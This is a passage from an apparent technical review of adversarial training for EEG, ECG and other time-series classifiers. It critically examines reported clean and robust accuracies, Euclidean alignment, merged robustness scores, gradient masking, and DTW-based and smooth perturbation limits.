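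The loss on the four-class data agrees with earlier work. Meng, Jiang and Wu (2023) compared a range of defences in *Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces*. Chen, Wang and Wu cite this benchmark as evidence that such defences tend to reduce clean accuracy on EEG, which their own method is meant to avoid.

A network's design can affect its robustness as much as adversarial training does. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, trained two networks normally on the same four-class recordings, with three random seeds. EEGNet and ShallowConvNet had almost the same clean accuracy (57.4% and 57.7%), but under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ their accuracy fell to 22.8% and 42.4% respectively. This gap of nearly 20 points is larger than the 13 points EEGNet gained from adversarial training.

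Rehman and Shafique's EEGNet was also much less robust than the normally trained EEGNet of Chen, Wang and Wu, which was still 35.9% accurate at twice the perturbation budget. A stronger attack is unlikely to explain the difference. Rehman and Shafique ran PGD with 20 steps and five random restarts, but even at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it lowered EEGNet's accuracy by less than one percentage point more than one-step FGSM did. Differences in preprocessing are a more likely cause. Rehman and Shafique kept frequencies from 4 to 38 Hz and standardised the signal with running estimates of its mean and variance, and both steps affect which perturbations a given $\varepsilon$ allows.

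The small gap between FGSM and PGD also suggests that one-step training is less risky here than on the UCR dataset Meat, where it gave almost no protection against BIM. At these small budgets, the gradient at the original trial already points in nearly the best direction for an attack. Training can still cause gradient masking, so the PGD results in the table are more convincing than FGSM results would be.

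### Euclidean alignment

Much of the difficulty with EEG comes from differences between recording sessions. Electrodes shift slightly, their contact with the skin changes, and people's brains and skulls differ. Euclidean alignment removes part of this variation before a network sees the data. Write a trial as a matrix $X_i$ with one row per electrode and one column per time point. For the $n$ trials of a session, the method computes the average

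$$\bar R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i X_i^{\top}$$

and transforms each trial to

$$\tilde X_i = \bar R^{-1/2} X_i .$$

If the readings average zero, $\bar R$ is proportional to the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each electrode's signal varies and how closely each pair varies together. After the transformation, the average matrix is the identity, so all channels have equal power and are uncorrelated on average. Every session goes through the same standardisation, so a pattern learned in one is more likely to hold in another. The calculation needs no labels, so it also works for a new, unlabelled session.

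Chen, Wang and Wu align the trials before training adversarially on them. On the four-class data, this raised EEGNet's clean accuracy from 60.78% to 73.28%, but most of the gain came from alignment.

| EEGNet, four classes | Clean accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training, no alignment | 60.78% | |
| Normal training, aligned trials | 69.79% | +9.01 points |
| Adversarial training, aligned trials | 73.28% | +3.49 points |

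Alignment therefore accounts for 72% of the improvement. Adversarial training should be compared with normal training of the aligned network, because aligning the data doesn't require adversarial examples. With alignment, adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points over normal training, whereas without alignment it lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points.

The reversal may have occurred because attacked trials can act as useful extra data, as they did on some small image datasets, but differences between sessions had hidden this benefit until alignment removed them. Alternatively, the same $\varepsilon$ may allow a milder perturbation after alignment. Small training budgets can raise clean accuracy while large ones lower it, as happened with Ma and Liang's heart recordings, so a milder perturbation could turn a loss into a gain.

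### Equal budgets before and after alignment

Chen, Wang and Wu compute their attacks on the aligned trials. Scaling $\varepsilon$ to the standard deviation accounts for a change in the signal's overall size, but not for the way alignment mixes the electrodes.

Suppose that two neighbouring electrodes each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their covariance matrix and its square root are

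$$\bar R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar R^{1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.53 \\ 0.53 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}.$$

(Dividing by the number of time points, as here, changes only the overall scale.) The aligned channels also have a standard deviation of 1, so a budget of 0.01 remains 0.01 after alignment. A perturbation $\tilde\delta$ of an aligned trial changes the original voltages by $\bar R^{1/2}\tilde\delta$. Raising both aligned channels by 0.01 therefore raises both original voltages by 0.0138, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.01 moves the original voltages by only 0.0032, in opposite directions.

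An attacker who perturbs aligned trials can therefore shift the two electrodes' voltages further in the same direction than before, but less than a third as far in opposite directions. To shift the original voltages by 0.01 each in opposite directions, the attacker would need a budget of 0.032 on the aligned trial. Signals from neighbouring electrodes usually correlate strongly, because the skull and scalp spread the brain's currents. If a classifier relies on differences between neighbouring electrodes, alignment alone will make it look more robust at the same $\varepsilon$.

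On the four-class data, alignment alone raised EEGNet's accuracy under PGD from 35.92% to 57.50%. This 21.6-point gain is larger than the 13.1 points from adversarial training alone. Part of the gain may come from a better classifier, since clean accuracy also rose, and part from a weaker attack.

Alignment sometimes lowers accuracy under attack. Under PGD, it reduced EEGNet's accuracy from 16.71% to 9.40% on a six-class dataset and ShallowCNN's from 44.39% to 39.28% on the two-class data. One possible explanation is that alignment strengthens the attack against classifiers that rely on signals common to many electrodes.

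Comparisons among aligned networks avoid this problem because the same perturbations are allowed for all of them. A comparison between aligned and unaligned networks must limit perturbations in the original voltages and use an attack that is computed through the alignment step. The size of alignment's effect on robustness remains uncertain until someone runs that comparison, though its effect on clean accuracy does not depend on the attack.

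### EEG studies from 2026

*SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) also reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy. It combines adversarial training with federated learning, in which each person's recordings stay on a local computer and only the network's weights go to a central server. Jia, Chen and Wu tested the method on people whose recordings were not used in training, using three datasets of motor imagery and two of the brain's response to a stimulus.

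Each local computer attacks its batch with FGSM and trains on the attacked trials. It also perturbs the weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$, the update is

$$\nu = \xi \, \|\theta\| \, \frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta + \nu).$$

The program moves the weights by a fraction $\xi$ of their size in the direction that raises the loss, computes a new gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors weights that keep the loss low even when changed slightly. The server then averages the networks, counting those from people with more trials more heavily.

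Finally, the normalisation layers use the mean and standard deviation of the current batch in both training and testing, so the network does not normalise unaltered test trials with statistics from attacked training trials. AdvProp addresses a similar mismatch between original and attacked series by giving each its own normalisation layers.

Jia and colleagues report that their method has higher clean and robust accuracy than 14 others, including some that pool everyone's recordings in one place. Because the method also includes batch-specific normalisation and weight perturbation, comparing it with other methods does not isolate the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy. The normalisation probably helps by itself, since it reduces differences between people much as alignment does.

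In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) report much larger changes in accuracy. They converted EEG recordings into spectrograms, images of how the strength of each frequency changes over time, and attacked them with FGSM. The attack reduced the accuracy of one network, DeepConvNet, from 47.7% on clean data to 6.2%. A robust version was 99.4% accurate at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Their own network was 88.2% accurate on clean data, and its robust version was 99.94% accurate under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

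That last figure cannot be the classifier's accuracy against every permitted perturbation. Spectrogram pixels range from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can set every pixel to 0.5 and turn any spectrogram into the same gray image. The classifier must give that image a single class, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of examples in the most common class, which is 25% with four equally common classes.

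A likely explanation is label leaking, in which a network learns to identify the class from the FGSM perturbation. Chowdhury and Hossain instead credit the spectrograms, consistent training settings and the averaging of several networks. They do not report the robust versions' accuracy on unaltered spectrograms, or any results under PGD, although they describe PGD as part of their evaluation. It is also unclear how they trained the robust versions, because they list adversarial training both as a keyword and as future work.

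Even a valid figure for accuracy under attack means little without clean accuracy. Rehman and Shafique removed the smallest 70% of EEGNet's weights to compress it for small devices. The compressed network was 24.0% accurate under PGD, slightly better than the original's 22.8%, but its clean accuracy was only 26.0%, close to random guessing among four classes, so the attack had little accuracy to reduce. By the usual definition, the attack success rate fell from about 60% to 8%, which would look like a strong defence. When they removed only half the weights, clean accuracy stayed at 58.4% and accuracy under PGD was 23.6%, so compression gave no real protection.

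### ECG results before and after adversarial training

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Ma and Liang give the clearest figures on how much clean accuracy ECG classifiers lose through adversarial training. They tested different training budgets on single heartbeats from MIT-BIH and longer recordings from CPSC2018. On MIT-BIH, training at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 2.7 points. A simpler fully connected network trained at the same budget lost 1.3 points, falling from 92.2% to 90.9%, while its accuracy under PGD at 0.1 rose from zero to 57.1%.

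The composition of the MIT-BIH test set makes these losses less precise than they look. It has 21,892 heartbeats, but only 162 are fusion beats, a mixture of a normal and an abnormal beat. Ma and Liang repeated examples from the rarer classes until all five were equally common. Each fusion beat then accounts for

$$\frac{20\%}{162} \approx 0.12$$

percentage points of accuracy, about 27 times as much as it would in the original test set. If the convolutional network's whole loss came from fusion beats, it would amount to about 22 heartbeats. Giving the classes equal weight is reasonable, because rare beats may be medically important, but accuracy for each class would show where the loss occurred.

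*Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (Ma and Liang, 2020) also reports accuracies for adversarially trained networks on CPSC2018, but these match the later publication's accuracies after rounding and come from the same experiment. The finding that small training budgets raise clean accuracy and large ones lower it therefore still depends on one set of networks and 450 test recordings.

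Ma and Liang also tested these networks against random noise and a smoothed attack, which averages the perturbation over neighbouring time points to remove jagged edges that would look implausible on an ECG. Averaging cannot increase the largest change, so the smoothed perturbations stay within the same L∞ bound.

| Training budget | Clean | PGD at 0.01 | Smoothed attack at 0.01 | Random noise at 0.05 |
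|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal training) | 79.6% | 0.4% | 55.3% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 82.7% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 80.2% |
| 0.05 | 73.1% | 57.3% | 34.2% | 58.7% |
| 0.1 | 62.9% | 50.7% | 32.9% | 48.9% |

For the normally trained network, PGD was much stronger than the smoothed attack. For the networks trained at 0.05 and 0.1, the smoothed attack was stronger, which shows that PGD had missed many successful perturbations. The network trained at 0.05 was at most 34.2% robust at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 23 points less than under PGD. If PGD used its default step size of 0.01 at this $\varepsilon$, each step was as large as the whole perturbation budget, so the attack could not make fine adjustments.

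The network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05 was also 21 points less accurate under the smoothed attack than the normally trained one, even though it was much more resistant to PGD perturbations of the same maximum size. The network trained at 0.01, by contrast, was more accurate than the normally trained one in every column of the table.

Random noise matters in practice because it resembles the interference from muscles and power lines in real recordings. On CPSC2018, with noise of up to 0.05, the normally trained network lost 4 points and the one trained at 0.05 lost more than 14. On MIT-BIH, by contrast, the convolutional network trained at 0.1 was 89.2% accurate under heavy noise of up to 0.3, compared with 74.3% after normal training. Clean accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how well a network will perform on ordinary, imperfect recordings.

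Ma and Liang designed an alternative to adversarial training that had a smaller effect on clean accuracy. Around any given input, a network built from common piecewise linear units computes its score for the true class as $z_y = w_y \cdot x + b_y$. As long as the perturbation is small enough for this formula to hold, it can change the score by at most $\varepsilon \|w_y\|_1$, where $\|w_y\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in $w_y$. Their loss penalises the ratio

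$$\frac{\varepsilon \, \|w_y\|_1}{|z_y|},$$

which they call the noise-to-signal ratio. On MIT-BIH, the convolutional network trained this way was 93.3% accurate on clean heartbeats and 72.4% under PGD at 0.1, better than adversarial training on both measures. It was also more accurate under the smoothed attack (85.4%, compared with 73.8%). Training took about as long as adversarial training. Both attacks use gradients, however, and the penalty acts directly on gradients, so an attack without them would be a useful further check.

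### A merged score for clean and robust accuracy

To choose settings for their methods, Ma and Liang combined clean and robust accuracy in a single score:

$$S = \sqrt{A_{\text{clean}} \times \bar A_{\varepsilon_{\max}}} .$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is clean accuracy, and $\bar A_{\varepsilon_{\max}}$ is the average accuracy under attack over all budgets from 0 to $\varepsilon_{\max}$. The average is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, divided by $\varepsilon_{\max}$. The maximum budget $\varepsilon_{\max}$ was 0.1 for MIT-BIH and 0.01 for CPSC2018, because larger perturbations made the heartbeats hard to recognise or were visible in the recordings.

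Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) report their results with the same score in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*. Their network, CASLCNet, learns to suppress internal features that attacks tend to activate. They trained it with MART, a relative of TRADES. Both methods penalise differences between the predictions for the original and attacked versions of an example, but MART multiplies this penalty by $1 - p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the original's true class. The penalty therefore has the most weight for examples that the network classifies wrongly or with little confidence. A separate term trains the network to classify the attacked version correctly.

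They report a score of 91.03% on MIT-BIH, from the following accuracies under PGD.

| Budget | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 92.44% |
| 0.01 | 92.18% |
| 0.03 | 91.19% |
| 0.05 | 90.39% |
| 0.1 | 85.26% |
| 0.2 | 53.28% |
| 0.3 | 23.24% |

Their printed formula multiplies clean accuracy by the average without taking a square root, which cannot give 91.03%. Accuracy never exceeds 92.44%, so neither does the average, and the product is at most $0.9244^2$, or 85.5%. The printed version must have omitted the square root in Ma and Liang's definition.

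Restoring it does not resolve everything, because the paper gives $\varepsilon_{\max}$ as 0.3. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an average accuracy of 65.7% over budgets from 0 to 0.3, and a score of

$$\sqrt{0.9244 \times 0.657} \approx 77.9\% .$$

Over budgets from 0 to 0.1, the average is 89.6%, and the score is

$$\sqrt{0.9244 \times 0.896} \approx 91.03\%,$$

exactly the published figure. The published score therefore leaves out the two largest budgets, where accuracy fell most. This does make it comparable with Ma and Liang's scores for MIT-BIH, which also stop at 0.1.

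On CPSC2018, Chen, Si and colleagues extended the range to 0.1, ten times the range Ma and Liang had used. The table below shows how this changes the scores, which come from the published PGD accuracies, joined by straight lines as before.

| Network on CPSC2018 | Clean accuracy | Score up to 0.01 | Score up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liang, normal training | 79.6% | 41.4% | 13.2% |
| Ma and Liang, adversarial training at 0.01 | 82.7% | 78.7% | 41.6% |
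| Ma and Liang, adversarial training at 0.05 | 73.1% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| Ma and Liang, adversarial training at 0.1 | 62.9% | 58.7% | 51.6% |
| Ma and Liang, noise-to-signal penalty | 83.3% | 79.7% | 47.0% |
| CASLCNet with MART | 84.9% | 85.0% | 83.0% |

Chen, Si and colleagues describe their score as more than 30% higher than those of earlier methods. CASLCNet scores 36 points higher than the noise-to-signal penalty over the wider range and 5 points higher over the narrower range.

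The range of perturbation sizes included in the score also determines which training budget looks best. When the score covers perturbations up to 0.01, Ma and Liang's best adversarially trained network is the one trained at 0.01, which had higher clean accuracy than the normally trained network. When it covers perturbations up to 0.1, the best is the one trained at 0.05, which lost 6.5 points of clean accuracy. Someone who chose a network by this score alone could miss that it lost clean accuracy in exchange for resisting perturbations large enough to see.

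This happens because the score depends on relative changes, so doubling the average accuracy under attack makes up for halving clean accuracy. Over the wider range, the normally trained network's average accuracy under attack is only 2.2%, so a rise to 4.4% would offset a fall in clean accuracy from 79.6% to 39.8%. A classifier that gives every recording the same class would score 11.1%, because it is right for one of the nine equally common classes at every budget. The normally trained network scores only 2 points more, although it classifies about four-fifths of unaltered recordings correctly.

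Readers cannot calculate CASLCNet's loss of clean accuracy because Chen, Si and colleagues give only merged scores for the version without adversarial training, such as 53.04% on MIT-BIH. If accuracy never rises with the budget, that version's clean accuracy on MIT-BIH is between 53.04% and 100%, so the effect of adversarial training could be anything from a gain of 39 points to a loss of nearly 8.

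### A stronger attack on the same network

CASLCNet's accuracy under PGD on CPSC2018 barely falls until the budget reaches 0.05. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 84.89%, the same as its clean accuracy. Chen, Si and colleagues also tried MI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, in which each step follows an accumulated total of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. At the same budget, MI-FGSM reduced accuracy to 61.33%, so PGD missed successful perturbations for at least 106 of the 450 test recordings.

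True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use any smaller perturbation. CASLCNet's robust accuracy is therefore at most 61.33% at every budget from 0.01 upwards, including 0.1, where it measured 74.67% under PGD. Applying this limit lowers its merged score over budgets up to 0.1 from 83.0% to at most about 73.5%. The other networks in the table were not tested with MI-FGSM, so their scores might fall too, and the size of CASLCNet's lead is unknown.

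Some of the attacks raised accuracy. Under FGSM at 0.01, CASLCNet classified 390 recordings correctly, eight more than without an attack. An effective attack should rarely do this, because the attacker could do better by leaving the recording unchanged. Together with the PGD results, this suggests gradient masking.

The network's final layers offer a possible cause. Each unit there computes

$$u(h) = \|h - w\|_\infty + b,$$

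the largest difference between any of its inputs and the corresponding stored value, plus a constant. Its output cannot change by more than the largest change in its inputs, which is why Chen, Si and colleagues chose it. But at any moment, the output depends on only one input, the one furthest from its stored value, and the gradient for all the others is zero. An attack that follows the latest gradient may keep pushing on a few features and miss the rest. Momentum combines gradients from many steps, which could explain why MI-FGSM did so much better.

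The limit on how much the outputs can change also applies only to these final layers. The earlier convolutional layers can still turn a small change in the ECG into a large change in the features, so the design does not guarantee robustness to perturbations of the recording itself.

The problem also affects comparisons between training methods. With CASLCNet on CPSC2018, the merged score was 52.3% for ordinary adversarial training, 74.6% for TRADES and 83.0% for MART, but all three scores depend on PGD. On MIT-BIH, PGD was a stronger attack than MI-FGSM. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy was 85.26% under PGD and 88.43% under MI-FGSM. Ordinary adversarial training and MART scored almost the same on this dataset, at 91.02% and 91.03%.

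## Perturbations defined for time series

Nearly all the adversarial training described so far limits the largest change at any single reading (an L∞ budget), a rule researchers took from work on images. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that this rule does not suit time series and causes part of the loss in clean accuracy. They reason that some series within the budget of a training example may belong to another class. Adversarial training gives those series the original label, so it teaches the network mistakes. Several researchers have therefore designed other limits on the attacker, and some report that training with them leaves clean accuracy unchanged or raises it.

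### Budgets that reach into another class

Suppose every series in class A is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and every series in class B has a small bump after the spike: (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.08, 0). A rule that assigns a series to class B if its fifth reading exceeds 0.04 classifies both correctly. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can raise the fifth reading of A to 0.1 and lower that of B to −0.02. A training set that mixes original and attacked series then contains four values of this reading: 0 and 0.1 for A, and 0.08 and −0.02 for B.

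| Fifth reading | −0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in training | B | A | B | A |

The original rule classifies only two of the four correctly. The best rule with a single threshold classifies three correctly. One such rule assigns everything below 0.09 to class B. It misclassifies the unaltered A, so clean accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

A budget below 0.04 removes this conflict, but it also rules out some changes that should not affect the class. If the spike comes one step late, the series becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Where exact timing is irrelevant, this is still class A, but two readings have changed by 1. Any L∞ budget $\varepsilon$ large enough to allow the delay also allows the bump, so permitting the delay while excluding the bump requires a different kind of limit.

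Belkhouja and Doppa support the argument with distances between real series. In Chlorine Concentration, some series from different classes are within 0.3 of each other in the L2 norm, and Belkhouja and Doppa report that FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ changed series by about 0.3 on average. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) gives a similar comparison for WISDM, a dataset of phone accelerometer readings. Some WISDM classes come within 2 of each other, and FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series.

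These figures show that the perturbations were as large as some gaps between classes, but not that they pointed across those gaps. A perturbation of 166 readings can point in a great many directions, and few of them lead to a particular neighbour in another class. The figures also don't show how many series have a neighbour that close.

Pialla and colleagues tested more directly whether attacks change the true class. They altered series from about 20 UCR datasets with their own smooth attack, then assigned each altered series the class of its nearest neighbour. On most datasets, most altered series kept their class. On each of three others (EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian), all the altered series were assigned to a single class. Pialla and colleagues conclude that the true classes had changed, but it would be odd for series from every class to turn into the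 same one. A difference in scale between the altered and stored series could also produce this result.

Other results suggest that wrong labels are not always the main cause of the loss in clean accuracy. AdvProp, which Ismail Fawaz tested on 85 datasets, also trains on attacked series with their original labels, but it avoided the loss by normalising attacked and clean series separately. Sarkar and colleagues allowed each reading to change by up to 0.33, and clean accuracy rose on seven of their eight datasets. The wrong-label explanation is most convincing for datasets like Chlorine Concentration, whose classes are known to lie close together.

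### Limits on statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa's replacement, TSA-STAT, limits how much an attack may change summary statistics of the series. They use the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). The attacker chooses a wrong target class $t$ and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\max\Big[\max_{k \neq t} z_k(x') - z_t(x'),\; \rho\Big] + \sum_i \big|S_i(x') - S_i(x)\big| .$$

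Here $z_k$ is the network's raw score for class $k$, and $S_i$ is one of the statistics. The first term falls as the target class's score rises relative to the others, and stops falling once it exceeds them all by 20, because $\rho = -20$. After that, the attack can lower the objective only by bringing the statistics back towards their original values.

The attack computes the altered series as a polynomial in the original, $x' = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2$, with separate coefficients for each reading. Belkhouja and Doppa prove that this allows more adversarial examples than adding a fixed perturbation. The extra terms make no difference for a single series, since $a_0$ alone can turn it into any other series. They matter when an attacker wants one formula that works on many series.

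The statistics themselves are a more serious problem, because none of them depends on the order of the readings. Reversing a series does not change its mean, standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis, but it can change its class. One of the test datasets, Synthetic Control, has a class of rising trends and a class of falling ones. Belkhouja and Doppa considered autocorrelation, which does depend on order, but they selected statistics by how well the attack converged.

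The limit also does little to exclude the bump that motivated it. Adding the bump to the six-point series raises the mean by 0.013 and lowers the standard deviation by 0.005. In a series of 166 readings, the same bump would change the mean by only 0.0005. Belkhouja and Doppa's plots for two datasets do show altered series that generally stay at least as close to the originals as those from PGD. Any such closeness is due to where gradient descent happens to stop, since the statistics alone would allow much larger changes.

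The TSA-STAT experiments used three convolutional networks and nine datasets, including Character Trajectories and three sets of cricket umpires' gestures. Training on TSA-STAT examples did not lower clean accuracy on any dataset. It raised one network's accuracy on Synthetic Control from 90% to 97%, and another's on Chlorine Concentration from 83% to 96%. Training on examples from FGSM, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small successful perturbation without a fixed limit on its size, lowered clean accuracy, and FGSM lowered it the most.

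The budgets for FGSM and PGD were below 0.4. If they were near that limit, they were several times the usual 0.1, and the loss in accuracy might come from the size of the perturbations rather than the L∞ norm. TSA-STAT attacks reached their target class at least 70% of the time in most settings, including against networks trained on FGSM or PGD. But Belkhouja and Doppa did not attack the TSA-STAT-trained networks with FGSM or PGD, so the results don't show which training gave more robustness under the same attack.

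### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures how different two series are after stretching or compressing them in time to match as well as possible. An alignment pairs the readings of one series with those of the other. It must pair the two first readings, pair the two last readings and never go backwards in either series, but one reading may pair with several. The DTW distance is the smallest sum of within-pair differences that any alignment gives.

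A program can find this minimum without trying every alignment. It fills a grid in which the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ readings of $x$ with the first $j$ readings of $z$. That cost is $|x_i - z_j|$ plus the smallest value among three neighbouring cells: the one above, the one to the left, and the one diagonally above to the left. (Cells in the first row or column have fewer neighbours to choose from.)

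For $x = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $z = (0, 0, 1, 0)$, the grid is as follows.

| | $z_1 = 0$ | $z_2 = 0$ | $z_3 = 1$ | $z_4 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_4 = 0$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom right cell gives a DTW distance of 0. The alignment with the smallest total difference pairs the first zero of $x$ with both leading zeros of $z$, the spike in $x$ with the spike in $z$, and the last two zeros of $x$ with the last zero of $z$. Comparing the series point by point would give a total difference of 2.

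Unlike an L∞ budget, a limit on DTW distance can separate the harmless delay from the bump in the six-point example.

| Change to (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | Largest change at a reading | Change in mean | DTW distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump of 0.08 (class B) | 0.08 | 0.013 | 0.08 |
| Spike one step later (still class A) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A DTW budget of 0.05 permits the delay and excludes the bump. This works only if the class doesn't depend on timing. If the classes differed in when the spike occurs, an attacker could turn a series from one class into one from the other even with a budget of zero.

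Replacing Euclidean distance with DTW without reducing the budget makes the problem worse. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa prove that every series within a given squared Euclidean distance of the original is also within the same DTW distance, and that the reverse is not true. The larger DTW set gives the attacker more options, which they present as an advantage, but it also includes any series from another class that the Euclidean set contains.

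Their method, DTW-AR, avoids recomputing the best alignment at every step of an attack. It picks a random alignment $P$ and keeps it fixed while gradient descent minimises the classification term from TSA-STAT plus

$$\alpha_1\, d_P(x, x') - \alpha_2\, d_{\text{diag}}(x, x') ,$$

where $d_P$ is the cost under that alignment and $d_{\text{diag}}$ is the point-by-point cost. Since DTW is the minimum over all alignments, it can never exceed $d_P$, so a low cost under the random alignment guarantees a low DTW distance. Different random alignments also produce different adversarial examples. The second term rewards examples that look distant point by point, which training on ordinary perturbations would miss.

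Belkhouja and colleagues report the following accuracies for a convolutional network on five datasets with several channels. The last column shows the accuracy of a simpler classifier that gives each series the label of the nearest training series in DTW distance.

| Dataset | Clean, normal training | Clean, DTW-AR training | DTW-AR attack, after DTW-AR training | Clean, nearest neighbour by DTW |
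|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40% | 42% | 82% | 38% |
| Epilepsy | 95% | 98% | 96% | 56% |
| ERing | 94% | 96% | 99% | 85% |
| Heartbeat | 70% | 75% | 96% | 63% |
| RacketSports | 86% | 86% | 92% | 75% |

Clean accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points across the five datasets and fell on none of them. Training on Euclidean perturbations lowered clean accuracy on at least one dataset for every attack used.

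The accuracies under attack are not credible measures of robustness. On four datasets, the network did better under attack than on unaltered series, and on AtrialFibrillation almost twice as well. An attacker would have caused more errors on those datasets by leaving the series unaltered. The test examples were ones that had fooled the original network, and the researchers did not recompute them for the new one.

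The network may instead have learned to recognise the attack, which would be a form of label leaking. Each example pushes a series towards a chosen wrong class, and Heartbeat has only two classes, so a network that detects the direction of the push can infer the true class. The same tests included FGSM and PGD examples made for the original network. These almost never succeeded, but that result could have the same explanation.

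The last column also casts doubt on DTW distance as a measure of whether two series belong to the same class. On Epilepsy, the nearest training series by DTW distance has the wrong class 44% of the time, while the convolutional network misclassifies only 5% of series. This weakens the check by Pialla and colleagues, who used the same kind of nearest-neighbour classifier to decide the true class of an altered series.

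### Training against an alignment kernel

Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, use a smoother relative of DTW. Their method, RO-TS, relies on the global alignment kernel, which takes every alignment into account and gives cheaper ones more weight:

$$k(x, x') = \sum_{P} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_P(x, x')}{\nu}\right), \qquad D(x, x') = -\nu \ln k(x, x') .$$

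For $x = (0, 1)$ and $x' = (0, 0.5)$, there are three alignments, with costs of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The DTW distance is the lowest, 0.5. With $\nu = 0.1$, the kernel distance $D$ is 0.499, because the lowest-cost alignment dominates the sum. With $\nu = 1$, all three contribute and $D$ is −0.18. A negative distance does not harm training, which depends only on how $D$ changes with the perturbation. Unlike DTW, $D$ is differentiable everywhere the individual costs are, so it is easier to use with gradients.

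RO-TS replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on distance:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) - \lambda\, D(x_i, x_i + \delta_i) \Big] .$$

The program keeps one perturbation for each training series, starting from zero. At each step it draws a small batch, updates the weights on the perturbed series, and then moves the perturbations in the direction that increases the bracketed quantity. Computing the kernel exactly would take time proportional to $T^2$, so the program estimates it from a sample of the alignments and keeps a moving average of the estimates.

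The experiments cover nine datasets, including ECG200, ECG5000 and Synthetic Control, with ten repetitions of each. Belkhouja and colleagues tested all the trained networks against FGSM, PGD and random noise, so this comparison is fairer than those for TSA-STAT and DTW-AR. They found that RO-TS gave higher accuracy than training on FGSM or PGD examples in most cases. They present the results as graphs without a table of clean accuracies, so there is no published number for the effect on clean accuracy.

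RO-TS surprisingly outperformed PGD training against PGD attacks, although a network usually best resists the attack it was trained on. The PGD-trained networks may have been a weak baseline. The researchers describe this kind of training as adding adversarial examples to the data. If they computed those examples only once, the attacks would have become much less effective as the networks changed.

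A second experiment partly addresses this objection by replacing the kernel in the RO-TS procedure with Euclidean distance. The kernel gave much better robustness on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about the same on Synthetic Control and ArticularyWR. This is the best evidence that the choice of distance matters, but it is not conclusive because the two distances have different scales. The same penalty weight $\lambda$ could allow large perturbations under one and small ones under the other.

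### Smooth perturbations

Pialla and colleagues were more concerned with visibility. BIM tends to push neighbouring readings to opposite ends of the budget, which produces a sawtooth that anyone can see on a smooth series. Their smooth gradient method looks for a perturbation $r$ that minimises

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x + r)\big) + \|r\|_2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} |r_t - r_{t+1}| .$$

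The first term rewards a large change in the network's prediction, the second keeps the perturbation small, and the third penalises jumps between neighbouring readings. A sawtooth that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 over ten readings has a jump penalty of 1.8. A hump that rises gradually from 0 to 0.1 and falls back to 0 has a penalty of 0.2, although both have an L∞ norm of 0.1.

The smooth perturbations were harder to detect than BIM's. A small network trained to tell altered series from originals was 62.0% accurate for BIM and 54.5% accurate for the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing. Smoothness also weakened the attack, which succeeded more often on almost every dataset without the jump penalty.

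After adversarial training, this attack failed completely on 72 UCR datasets, but that is weak evidence of robustness. Pialla and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the prediction, so the attack would also never succeed against a network that always predicted the same class. They give no clean accuracy that would rule this out, and they did not test the trained networks against BIM or any other attack.

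### Training on warped series

Time warping can also be used as a defence, as Yamashita and Iwana (2024) propose in *Improving the Robustness of Time Series Neural Networks from Adversarial Attacks*. The DTW-AR experiments suggest that the choice of warp matters. Random warps, like random noise, seldom produce the changes to which a network is vulnerable. For comparison, Belkhouja and colleagues trained networks on randomly warped series, made by deleting some readings and stretching the rest to the original length. Clean accuracy fell from 95% to 90% on Epilepsy and from 94% to 90% on ERing. Under DTW-AR attacks, these networks were 20% to 52% accurate across the five datasets.

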